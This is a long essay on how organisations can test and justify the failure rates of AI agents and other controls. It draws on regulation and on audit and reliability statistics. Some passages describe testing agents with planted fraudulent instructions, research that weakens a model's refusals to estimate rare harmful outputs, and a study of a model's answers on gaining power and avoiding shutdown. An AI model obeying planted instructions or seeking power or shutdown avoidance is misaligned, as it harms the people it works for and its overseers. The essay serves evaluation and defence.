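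Generative AI is harder to fit into this system. Sensitivity and specificity can be measured only when each case has a right answer, and a chatbot that discusses a patient's symptoms can make many errors that are neither false positives nor false negatives. The FDA asked its digital health advisers about generative devices in November 2024. A year later it consulted them about mental health chatbots, which might give a harmful reply only after a long conversation.

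The FDA proposed a general method for assessing AI that produces evidence about drugs in another 2025 draft. Bioprocess Guide's *Regulation and Governance*, part of an online textbook, describes its seven steps. A company states the question the model is meant to answer and how it will use the output. It then judges the risk from how heavily the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. Finally, it plans tests in proportion to that risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. A model that marks batches for a person to examine would need less evidence than one that releases batches itself, even if both had the same error rate.

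### A warning letter about unchecked AI

A company that has no evidence can't use any of these methods. In October 2025, FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs, and found insects and filth in the factory. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. It had also sold its products without first validating its manufacturing process, and when the inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement.

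In its warning letter, the FDA cited the company for failing to review the documents the AI had produced. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any AI agent's output or recommendation that it uses for manufacturing compliance. Outsourced Pharma (2026) describes the letter as the first in which the FDA treated misuse of AI as a separate manufacturing violation. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that it was the fourth to mention AI. An attorney told Eglovitch (*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, 2026) that the letter did not mean the agency was against AI.

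The letter is weak evidence about how the FDA would treat a well-tested system, because Purolea had tested almost nothing. But the FDA demanded human clearance without making an exception for an AI with a low error rate. It based the demand on an older rule that a manufacturer's quality unit must approve or reject its procedures and specifications. An inspection machine can replace the person who looks at vials if it performs as well, but the quality unit's approval is meant to ensure that somebody takes responsibility, which a measured error rate does not do.

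### Loosening oversight in stages

Utah is testing how far it can reduce physician approval of AI-issued prescriptions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, physicians review only a sample each week, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

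ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that, according to the company, physicians review a 10 per cent sample of prescriptions each month and every case with a side effect. Moving to the next stage requires at least 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The first target is moderately informative. A system that agrees with physicians on 95 per cent of patients in the long run has about a 62 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100 in the first stage, while one that agrees on 90 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance. However, a physician who sees the proposed prescription before deciding may tend to accept it, so agreement could overstate how often the system is right.

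The absence of serious adverse events shows much less, because even if the system seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 61 per cent chance (0.999^500) of no such harm among 500 patients. The pilot is defensible mainly because fixed limits, which serve the same purpose as a payment cap written into code, make serious harm unlikely. The system can choose only from approved treatments, none of which is taken by mouth, and it does not handle severe acne.

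Utah relaxes some of its rules under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), but does not endorse the system. The company cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, and state-approved outside auditors may receive data to check the results. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state cannot waive federal law, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

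An earlier Utah pilot, run with the company Doctronic, covers riskier drugs. It uses AI to renew prescriptions for 192 medicines for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension (Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that agreements like Doctronic's are meant to find out whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules.

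Results from the first five months suggested that the system generally agreed with physicians. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

### What suits a safeguard with no known mechanism

Medicine can accept a safeguard without knowing how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials showed that it works, though researchers still don't fully understand why. Doctors monitor the level in each patient's blood because too much is poisonous.

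Alignment training, which leaves no rule to inspect, is in a similar position. The methods for visual inspection and diagnostic devices suit it best, because they require no theory of how the safeguard works. A company could plant fraudulent instructions in a few hundred invoices, mix those invoices with ordinary ones, and count how often its AI agent obeys the instructions. It could also give the same invoices to its clerks to find out whether the agent does better than they do. The result would apply only to the kinds of fraud in the test, just as the result of a Knapp test applies only to the kinds of defects in the vials.

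Utah's staged approach could then limit the damage while the company learned how the agent performed on real invoices. It would work best for common, minor errors that a reviewer can recognise and reverse. A fraud that occurs once in 50,000 invoices would probably not appear until long after the company had stopped checking every payment.

The method for sterilisation is the only one of these that supports a claim of one failure in a million, and it is the least suitable for alignment training. Manufacturers can extrapolate from one non-sterile sample in 100 because they know how microbial survival changes with the dose. Nobody has established a comparable law for how a model's failure rate falls with more training. If a model obeys one planted instruction in 100 and the developer doubles the training, the developer has to test again to find out whether the rate has fallen to one in 200,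 to one in 10,000, or hardly at all.

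## Whether the law asks for an outcome or for reasonable measures

Suppose the company tests its accounts-payable agent on planted invoices and finds that it obeys one in 100 of the instructions hidden in them. Whether the company can defend that rate when something goes wrong depends partly on which law applies. If the agent leaks the personal details of a supplier's staff, a European court would consider whether the company's precautions were good enough. But if the agent pays a supplier on the US sanctions list, the company has broken the law however good its precautions were.

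Lawyers in the French tradition call a duty to take reasonable measures an obligation of means, and a duty to achieve an outcome an obligation of result. Some of the disagreement between the three views probably comes from people having different duties in mind. A probabilistic control can satisfy an obligation of means, but under an obligation of result it can only reduce the number of breaches and what they cost.

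### A data breach in Bulgaria

In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and published personal data. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that criminals might misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The agency produced documents about its security measures and argued that it was not liable for a crime by outsiders. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's highest court how to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

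The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) that a breach by outsiders does not by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. The GDPR requires measures that are "appropriate" to the risk, which the Court read as requiring organisations to manage the risk of breaches, not eliminate it. The Court added that the GDPR's requirement that organisations be able to demonstrate that their measures are appropriate would make no sense if they had to prevent every breach.

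But the Court put the burden of proof on the organisation, so the woman did not have to show that the agency's security was poor. It reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect and that organisations should have an incentive to do everything in their power to prevent breaches.

National courts have to judge the measures in two stages. They first identify the risks, including how likely a breach is and how much harm it could do. They then decide whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the data processing. They must examine how the organisation applied the measures and their "practical effects" on security, not only what it intended to do.

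A measured failure rate is useful evidence at the second stage. Suppose a company's filter stops 98 per cent of outgoing emails that wrongly contain personal data. If similar filters at the same price stop 99.5 per cent, the company will struggle to defend its choice, especially if the emails contain medical records. If nothing affordable does better and the data are mostly work phone numbers, 98 per cent may be enough. The acceptable failure rate can fall as technology improves, even if the law stays the same. The Court named no rate, but it said the required measures are intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". A company that chose its rate mainly for convenience would probably fail that test.

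The Court also said that judges must make their own objective assessment and may not automatically infer from a favourable expert report that the security was appropriate. They may do without such a report if they have other good evidence, such as a recent review by an independent public authority. A judge would presumably treat an auditor's clean opinion on an AI safeguard the same way, as useful evidence that the judge could still reject.

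### "Reasonably designed" programmes in US finance

US law on money laundering also requires reasonable measures rather than a particular outcome. Under it, a bank's programme should be "reasonably designed to assure and monitor compliance" and direct more resources to riskier customers. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which administers the law, says its existing rules contain no standard for whether a programme is effective, and in April it proposed one (FinCEN, 2026).

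In its proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), FinCEN states that it is "not possible" for a bank to detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. A programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse of the bank. For the programme to be effective, the bank must first establish it by designing it properly and keeping the design up to date. The bank must then maintain the programme by implementing it "in all material respects". These two requirements correspond closely to what auditors call design effectiveness and operating effectiveness.

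If a bank has established its programme properly, regulators could take enforcement action or significant supervisory action only over a significant or systemic failure to implement it, not over isolated or technical lapses. FinCEN would set no such limit for failures of design, and a probabilistic control's expected misses come from its design. If an analyst forgets to review one alert, the limit would protect the bank. But if a model misses 7 per cent of suspicious accounts because of where the bank set its threshold, the bank would have to show that the threshold was reasonable.

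FinCEN's example of a design that fails is a bank that finds through its own testing that a new type of customer is high-risk, but keeps treating those customers as low-risk. A weakness found by testing a safeguard can therefore become a violation if the bank ignores it.

In the proposal, FinCEN encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI, and says that responsible experiments will not by themselves increase the risk of a significant action. It does not specify an acceptable miss rate for these tools or for older ones. It also shares some of the industry's concern that the regulators' guidance on model risk may be too burdensome and a poor fit for models that detect financial crime. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and on 26 October the law firm still described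 the banking agencies' rules as proposals.

The SEC uses the same phrase in its market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to limit financial and regulatory risks. These controls include automatic checks that block orders above preset credit limits. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million under this rule. Faulty trading software had cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, but the fine was for inadequate controls, not simply for sending bad orders.

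### Sanctions and strict liability

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), another part of the US Treasury, publishes a list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. Civil liability is strict, so a company can break the law without knowing that its customer is on the list. In February 2026, IMG Academy, a Florida sports school, agreed to pay $1.72 million over 89 apparent violations, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). The school had accepted tuition from listed people with ties to a Mexican drug cartel. OFAC stressed in that case that liability does not depend on intent, National Law Review reports.

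A control that gives the same answer every time can still fail to secure the outcome the law requires. This weakens an argument that proponents of the second view might make, that an outcome duty calls for such a control. On 24 February 2015, OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps in Apple's App Store, for its part in a steroid-trafficking network. Apple used a control of this kind to check its developers against the new names the same day, but found no match and went on selling the apps for about two years.

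OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) reports Apple's explanation that its screening tool failed to match "SIS DOO", in capitals in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The same notice also quotes the list entry as "SIS D.O.O.", which differs from Apple's version only in punctuation, so capital letters may not have been the cause, although the story is often retold that way. Either way, the tool would have missed SIS every time Apple ran it. Engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one built into a design that recurs whenever the same conditions do. An auditor using benchmarking could have confirmed each year that the tool had not changed, and the flaw would have remained.

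The tool was only part of the problem. Apple had the right address for SIS on file but missed the match. Its records also identified the owner, whom OFAC had listed too, as an "account administrator", but Apple screened only people recorded as "developers".

Bank of Scotland made a similar mistake more recently. In February 2023, a man under UK sanctions opened an account with one of its brands, using a British passport that spelled his name differently from the sanctions list. According to Duane Morris' *United Kingdom* (2026), the bank's screening system could not match the two transliterations from Cyrillic. The bank processed 24 payments worth more than £77,000 in just over two weeks. The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI, 2026) noted that strict liability applied to all the breaches.

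Screening software can handle such variations by measuring how similar two names are. One common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and divides by the length of the longer name:

similarity = 1 − (changes ÷ length of longer name)

"Sergey" and "Sergei" differ by one change in six characters, so they are 83 per cent similar. "Yuri" and "Iurii", two spellings of another Russian name, differ by two changes in five, so they are 60 per cent similar. A bank that flags everything above 80 per cent would catch only the first pair. Lowering the threshold to 55 per cent would catch both but also flag many more innocent customers. The software is deterministic, but the bank should still expect it to miss some share of listed people.

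Under strict liability, the bank can use the miss rate to estimate how many violations to expect. If 50 listed people a year try to open accounts and the software misses 2 per cent of them, the bank should expect to miss one person a year. If the misses are independent, it has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of missing at least one. A better system that misses 0.5 per cent would cut that chance to about 22 per cent. The bank has good reason to buy the better system, but it would still be in violation in any year when a listed person got through.

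### How a compliance programme affects the penalty

Strict liability does not mean an automatic fine. Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), the agency can take no action, send a cautionary letter, record a violation without a fine, or impose a penalty. If it decides on a penalty, the starting amount depends on whether the case was "egregious" and whether the company reported itself:

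| | Company reported itself | Company did not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the value of the transactions, up to a cap | An amount from a schedule based on transaction value, up to a cap |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum | Up to the legal maximum |

OFAC then adjusts this amount for factors such as recklessness, managers' awareness of the problem, the compliance programme in place at the time, and what the company did afterwards. In its compliance framework, OFAC says an effective programme may also affect whether it treats a case as egregious. It does not legally require a formal programme, but it expects companies that use screening software to calibrate it to their risks and test it routinely. It lists faulty screening filters among the common causes of violations, including filters that miss alternative spellings such as "Kuba" for "Cuba".

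In Apple's case, the maximum legal penalty was $74.3 million. Apple had reported itself and OFAC judged the case non-egregious, so the starting amount was $576,434, half of the $1,152,868 that Apple had collected from customers who downloaded the apps. If OFAC had judged the case egregious, the starting amount could have been up to $37 million. Apple settled for $466,912.

OFAC counted Apple's compliance programme against it in the adjustment, saying that the number of violations, their duration and the "multiple points of failure" in the programme showed reckless disregard for the law. Apple had also continued some payments for months after it identified SIS in February 2017. In Apple's favour, OFAC noted that the payments were small compared with its total transactions, that it had no recent violations and that it had answered questions promptly.

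The comparison with total transactions is the closest OFAC came to giving credit for a low error rate. But it used all of Apple's business as the denominator, and almost any large company would look good on that measure. OFAC did not report the failure rate per demand, which would be the share of listed developers that Apple's screening missed. A company could use its AI screener's low miss rate to argue for a smaller penalty, but not to deny the violation.

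In the UK, self-reporting cut Bank of Scotland's penalty from £320,000 to £160,000, according to WilmerHale's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026). OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) says the regulator also considers weaknesses in screening, escalation and training when it assesses a breach.

### What to document under each kind of duty

Where the duty is to take reasonable measures, the organisation should be able to prove that its choice was sensible at the time. For a filter with a 2 per cent miss rate, it would record the harm a miss could do, the alternatives it considered, their cost and miss rates, and why it accepted 2 per cent. It should write this down before any breach, because a later justification will look like an excuse. It also needs dated test results for each version of the filter, and a record of what it changed when the results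 were bad. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a well-argued policy is not enough without evidence of how the filter worked in practice.

Where the duty is to achieve an outcome, the organisation should record the 2 per cent as a forecast of violations, not as a tolerance, because the law allows no misses. It should also record how it plans to find and stop those violations. For sanctions, the plans could include rescreening all existing customers whenever the list or the software changes. Apple found SIS only after it had improved its tool. The organisation should also log each screening decision with the software version and data used, so that it can work out when a fault began and which payments it affected. It may need these details for self-reporting, because OFAC gives no credit for a report that is materially incomplete.

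Forecasting violations in writing carries some legal risk. OFAC considers whether managers knew of a problem and whether they ignored warning signs, so a memo predicting one missed customer a year could become evidence of recklessness. Not measuring the rate is probably worse, because OFAC expects routine testing and asks companies that find a weakness to use compensating controls until they fix the cause. The safer course is to record the miss rate and what the company did about it, such as adding a second check on addresses and owners' names.

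## Whether testing can show a low enough failure rate

A company can record a miss rate only if it has measured one. It could do so for the accounts-payable agent, which obeyed one planted instruction in 100. Suppose the company replaces that agent with a payments agent that has had better alignment training and will receive about 5,000 improper requests a year. In tests, the new agent refuses every improper request. Its failure rate is probably lower but unlikely to be zero, and the company can't determine the rate from passes alone. The number of improper payments the company should plan for depends on how many tests it ran and how similar those tests were.

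### How auditors choose a sample

Auditors have the same problem with clerks, because they seldom check every invoice a clerk approved, and the ones they pick may happen to look better than the rest. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, the sample size depends on three figures. The tolerable rate is the highest rate of deviation at which the auditor would still rely on the control as planned. The expected rate is the auditor's estimate of the true rate. The risk of over-reliance is the chance that the sample looks good enough even though the true rate is above the tolerable one.

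The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5 per cent or less if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and won't test it in other ways. If the auditor has other evidence, or plans to rely on the control less, 10 per cent or more may be reasonable. For the risk of over-reliance, it mentions 5 to 10 per cent. Auditors may choose a sample by judgement, but it should ordinarily be at least about as large as a well-designed statistical sample.

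The AICPA publishes tables of sample sizes, so few auditors do the arithmetic themselves. The sizes follow from the binomial formula that also describes missed vials and VaR exceptions. For a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of over-reliance, the formula gives:

| Deviations found | Items the auditor must have tested |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |
| 4 | 181 |

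If the tolerable deviation rate is 5 per cent, an auditor who expects no deviations can plan to test 59 items. But if a filter misses one case in fifty, a sample of 59 would include at least one miss about 70 per cent of the time, so the auditor would do better to plan for 181 items and allow up to four misses. The required sample grows quickly as the expected rate approaches the tolerable one. At a tolerable rate of 3 per cent, the same filter would need roughly 800 items.

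### What a clean set of tests proves

If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of improper requests, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor picks a small probability α, such as 5 per cent, and finds the failure rate at which a clean run would be exactly that unlikely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = α

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

If the agent's failure rate were higher than *p*, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The auditor therefore treats *p* as an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. When the number of tests, *n*, is large, this bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

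| Clean tests | Confidence | Upper bound on failure rate | Improper payments a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90% | 8.8% | 440 |
| 60 | 95% | 4.9% | about 240 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.0001% | 0.005 |

Auditors often test 25 items for a manual control that people perform many times a day. In a PCAOB example with a tolerable rate of 5 per cent, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the sampling risk is acceptably low. The payments agent could meet that standard and still make 240 improper payments a year. Even after 3,000 tests without a failure, it could still make about five a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent makes fewer than one a year, the company would need about 15,000 tests without a failure, three times the number of improper requests the agent receives in a year.

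The bound is a worst case, so the agent's actual failure rate may be far lower. People also tend to misread the 95 per cent confidence level as a 95 per cent chance that this agent's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. Nobody can calculate that chance without some opinion about the agent formed before the tests.

### When one test fails

If the agent makes one improper payment in the 3,000 tests, the 95 per cent bound rises from 0.1 to 0.16 per cent, or from five to about eight improper payments a year. To bring it back to 0.1 per cent, the company would need about 4,740 tests in total with no second failure. The increase is larger in a sample of 60 items, where one deviation raises the bound from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent and two raise it to 10.1 per cent. The PCAOB says that two or more deviations in 60 may make the risk unacceptably high for a tolerable rate of 5 per cent. It doesn't discuss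 a single deviation, although the bound of 7.7 per cent already exceeds that rate.

A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a target of one in 1,000, but it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least one of 3,000 tests. The company may then be tempted to keep testing until the results look acceptable, which weakens the evidence. If an auditor extends the sample to 93 whenever the first 60 items contain one deviation, a control with a true deviation rate of 5 per cent will pass about 7.3 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent without the extension. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the rule for extending the sample before the tests start.

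The PCAOB expects auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number. If the agent's one failure was on the only request in Portuguese, its failure rate on Portuguese requests could be far higher than one in 3,000.

The company would probably retrain the agent after the failure, and its 3,000 tests would then have been run on an agent it no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this point about ordinary programs. A repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. Engineers can be confident that the repaired program is as reliable as the old one only after running it for a long time without failure. This applies at least as strongly to a model, since retraining can change its responses to requests unrelated to the failure.

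### A hundred versions of the same test

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Writing 3,000 different realistic scenarios is expensive, so the company might write 30 and use software to produce 100 variants of each, with different names, amounts and wording. If the agent refuses to act on one version of a fake email from the finance director, it will probably refuse most of the others, so the hundredth version adds little evidence.

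Survey statisticians allow for this with a correction called the design effect:

effective number of tests = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of variants per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same scenario, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. With 100 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. The bound returns to about 4.9 per cent, or nearly 250 improper payments a year. Adding variants would hardly help, because at this correlation 30 scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 60 independent tests.

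The design effect was made for estimating averages, and it is a cautious rule when no test fails. A more detailed beta-binomial model, which gives each scenario its own failure rate, has a bound of about 1.9 per cent, or 96 payments a year, at the same correlation. That is still 19 times the figure for independent tests. If every test passed, the company can't estimate the correlation from those results, but it might get a rough figure from an older agent that failed some of the same tests.

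In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had an estimated chance of about one in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 28 per cent chance for one rewording of that request. A company that tests each scenario in only one wording could therefore miss a serious weakness.

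Testing each request only once can also miss failures. In another experiment, Angell and colleagues gave five open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. The figures for Microsoft's Phi-4 were 1.0 and 27.1 per cent.

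### How far testing can go

Safety engineers argued about the limits of testing in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of passenger aircraft. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testing one copy for that long would take more than 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

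Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined predicting a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as engineers remove bugs. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They did allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test quickly. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to show the required reliability. A system that gets one input a month needs only 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second. The payments agent is closer to the second case because it receives an improper request about once every 105 minutes. At ten seconds per test, the company could run 3 million tests on 100 copies of the agent in three and a half days.

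The company would then run out of good tests before it ran out of computing time. It would need enough different scenarios to be equivalent to 3 million independent tests, and a reliable way to mark the results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that cheap computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but point out that confidence then depends on whether engineers can trust the software that runs the tests and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is correct. If the company's oracle detects only 80 per cent of improper payments, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.125 per cent instead of 0.1. If it can't detect a certain kind of fraud at all, clean tests provide no evidence about the failure rate for that kind, however many are run.

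Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence available. They reject the reading of other engineers, who have often cited the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate a rate below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level but recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

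### What earlier evidence can add

An auditor might reasonably expect a lower failure rate from an agent whose developer has a good record. With Bayesian statistics, the auditor can include that expectation as a prior belief about the failure rate and update it as test results come in.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered someone with no prior opinion about a system. If that person sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). The formula is also almost exact for a count of requests. After 3,000 clean tests, the payments agent has a 37.5 per cent chance (3,000 ÷ 8,000) of getting through a year of 5,000 improper requests without a failure. It has only an even chance of getting through the next seven months or so.

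To claim much more than this, the assessor must start with a strong belief that they can justify. That belief could come from the developer's record. If all *n* of its previous products met the target, and the assessor started with no opinion of the developer, the probability that the next one will is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. This figure holds only if someone has established that all eight met the target, and if the new product resembles them. The resemblance is doubtful for AI models, which can differ a lot from one version to the next.

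An assessor usually can't describe a prior belief in full detail, and small differences in it can change the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes one limited statement and the calculation assumes the least favourable beliefs that are consistent with it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, laid the groundwork for this approach. Suppose the assessor has a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very low figure ε. After *n* clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than a less demanding figure *b* is at least:

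θ(1 − ε)^*n* ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)^*n*]

If the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident that the payments agent fails no more than once in 10,000 requests, about 830 tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000. Unlike the 95 per cent in the sampling tables, this figure is the probability that the agent's failure rate is that low. An assessor who starts out only 50 per cent confident needs about 3,270 such tests, so the prior does not reduce the testing required.

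Even the stronger belief reduces the number of tests needed by only a factor of three or four. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 10 million would still need about 830,000 clean tests to show a rate of one in a million.

### Making rare failures common

Language models have no equivalent of the kill rate that makers of sterile drugs extrapolate from, but researchers have been trying a method called importance sampling. They make a modified copy of the model that misbehaves much more often, count its failures, and give each failure a lower weight to correct for the change:

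estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)

The sum is over the failures among *N* responses. For each failure *y*, *p*(*y*) is the probability that the original model would give that response, and *q*(*y*) is the probability that the modified model would. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 responses from a modified payments agent are improper payments, and each was 10,000 times as likely from the modified agent as from the original. The original's failure rate on that request is then about 300 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10,000, or three in 100,000. With ordinary testing, the company would need about 100,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate was no higher than that.

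Researchers can calculate both *p* and *q* from the two models' token probabilities. Nobody can do the same with a clerk.

Angell and colleagues made their modified models by adding a fixed pattern to the original's internal signals, which weakened its tendency to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a failure rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their results against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which measures failures that rare only roughly. They also relied on another model to judge which answers were harmful.

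Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of much rarer events. They retrained the copy to make the event more likely, while penalising it for moving too far from the original. In one set of tests, the event was a particular word appearing in a 50-token text from GPT-2 Small, with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. They needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary sampling needed 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples, but the whole process still used less than 1/800 of the computation.

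They chose such simple events because they could calculate the true probabilities independently. The method saved less computation on more complicated events. When three particular words all had to appear, in any order, it reduced the computation by a factor of at most 11, and for the more common of these events it needed more computation than ordinary sampling. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and their errors on it were generally larger.

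The main danger with importance sampling is that the modified copy may find one way of failing and miss another. The estimate will then usually be too low, and Yang and colleagues warn that their own measure of its stability can look fine when this happens. Related methods have similar problems:

- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods which search for inputs that trigger a failure often find none for the rarest failures, and so produce an estimate of zero.
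- Yang and colleagues tested the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which makes a series of small edits to a text. It worked for moderately rare events but found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

An auditor could easily mistake an estimate of zero for good news.

A newer method does not need a modified copy of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, have the original model write many responses in parallel and pause at intervals. At each pause, they duplicate the unfinished responses that seem to be heading for a failure, discard some of the others, and adjust the responses' weights so that the total probability stays the same. They prove that the estimate is correct on average, however they sort the responses. A single run can still miss the failure, because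 the errors cancel out only over many runs.

Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a hosted model would have to rely on the developer or on an outside tester the developer gives access to. The methods of Angell, Yang and Liu estimate how often a model fails on a given request, but they don't by themselves show how many of next year's requests the agent will handle badly.

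### Forecasting from the worst test cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, address that problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model will misbehave, even if it has behaved well so far. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, but a few are higher, and the highest tends to grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

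The forecasting method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line from a test of 1,000 requests gives a forecast of the worst case among 100,000.

The method was tested on several Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which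 takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. They tried to forecast what share of the instructions would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer, using samples in which none did. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method.

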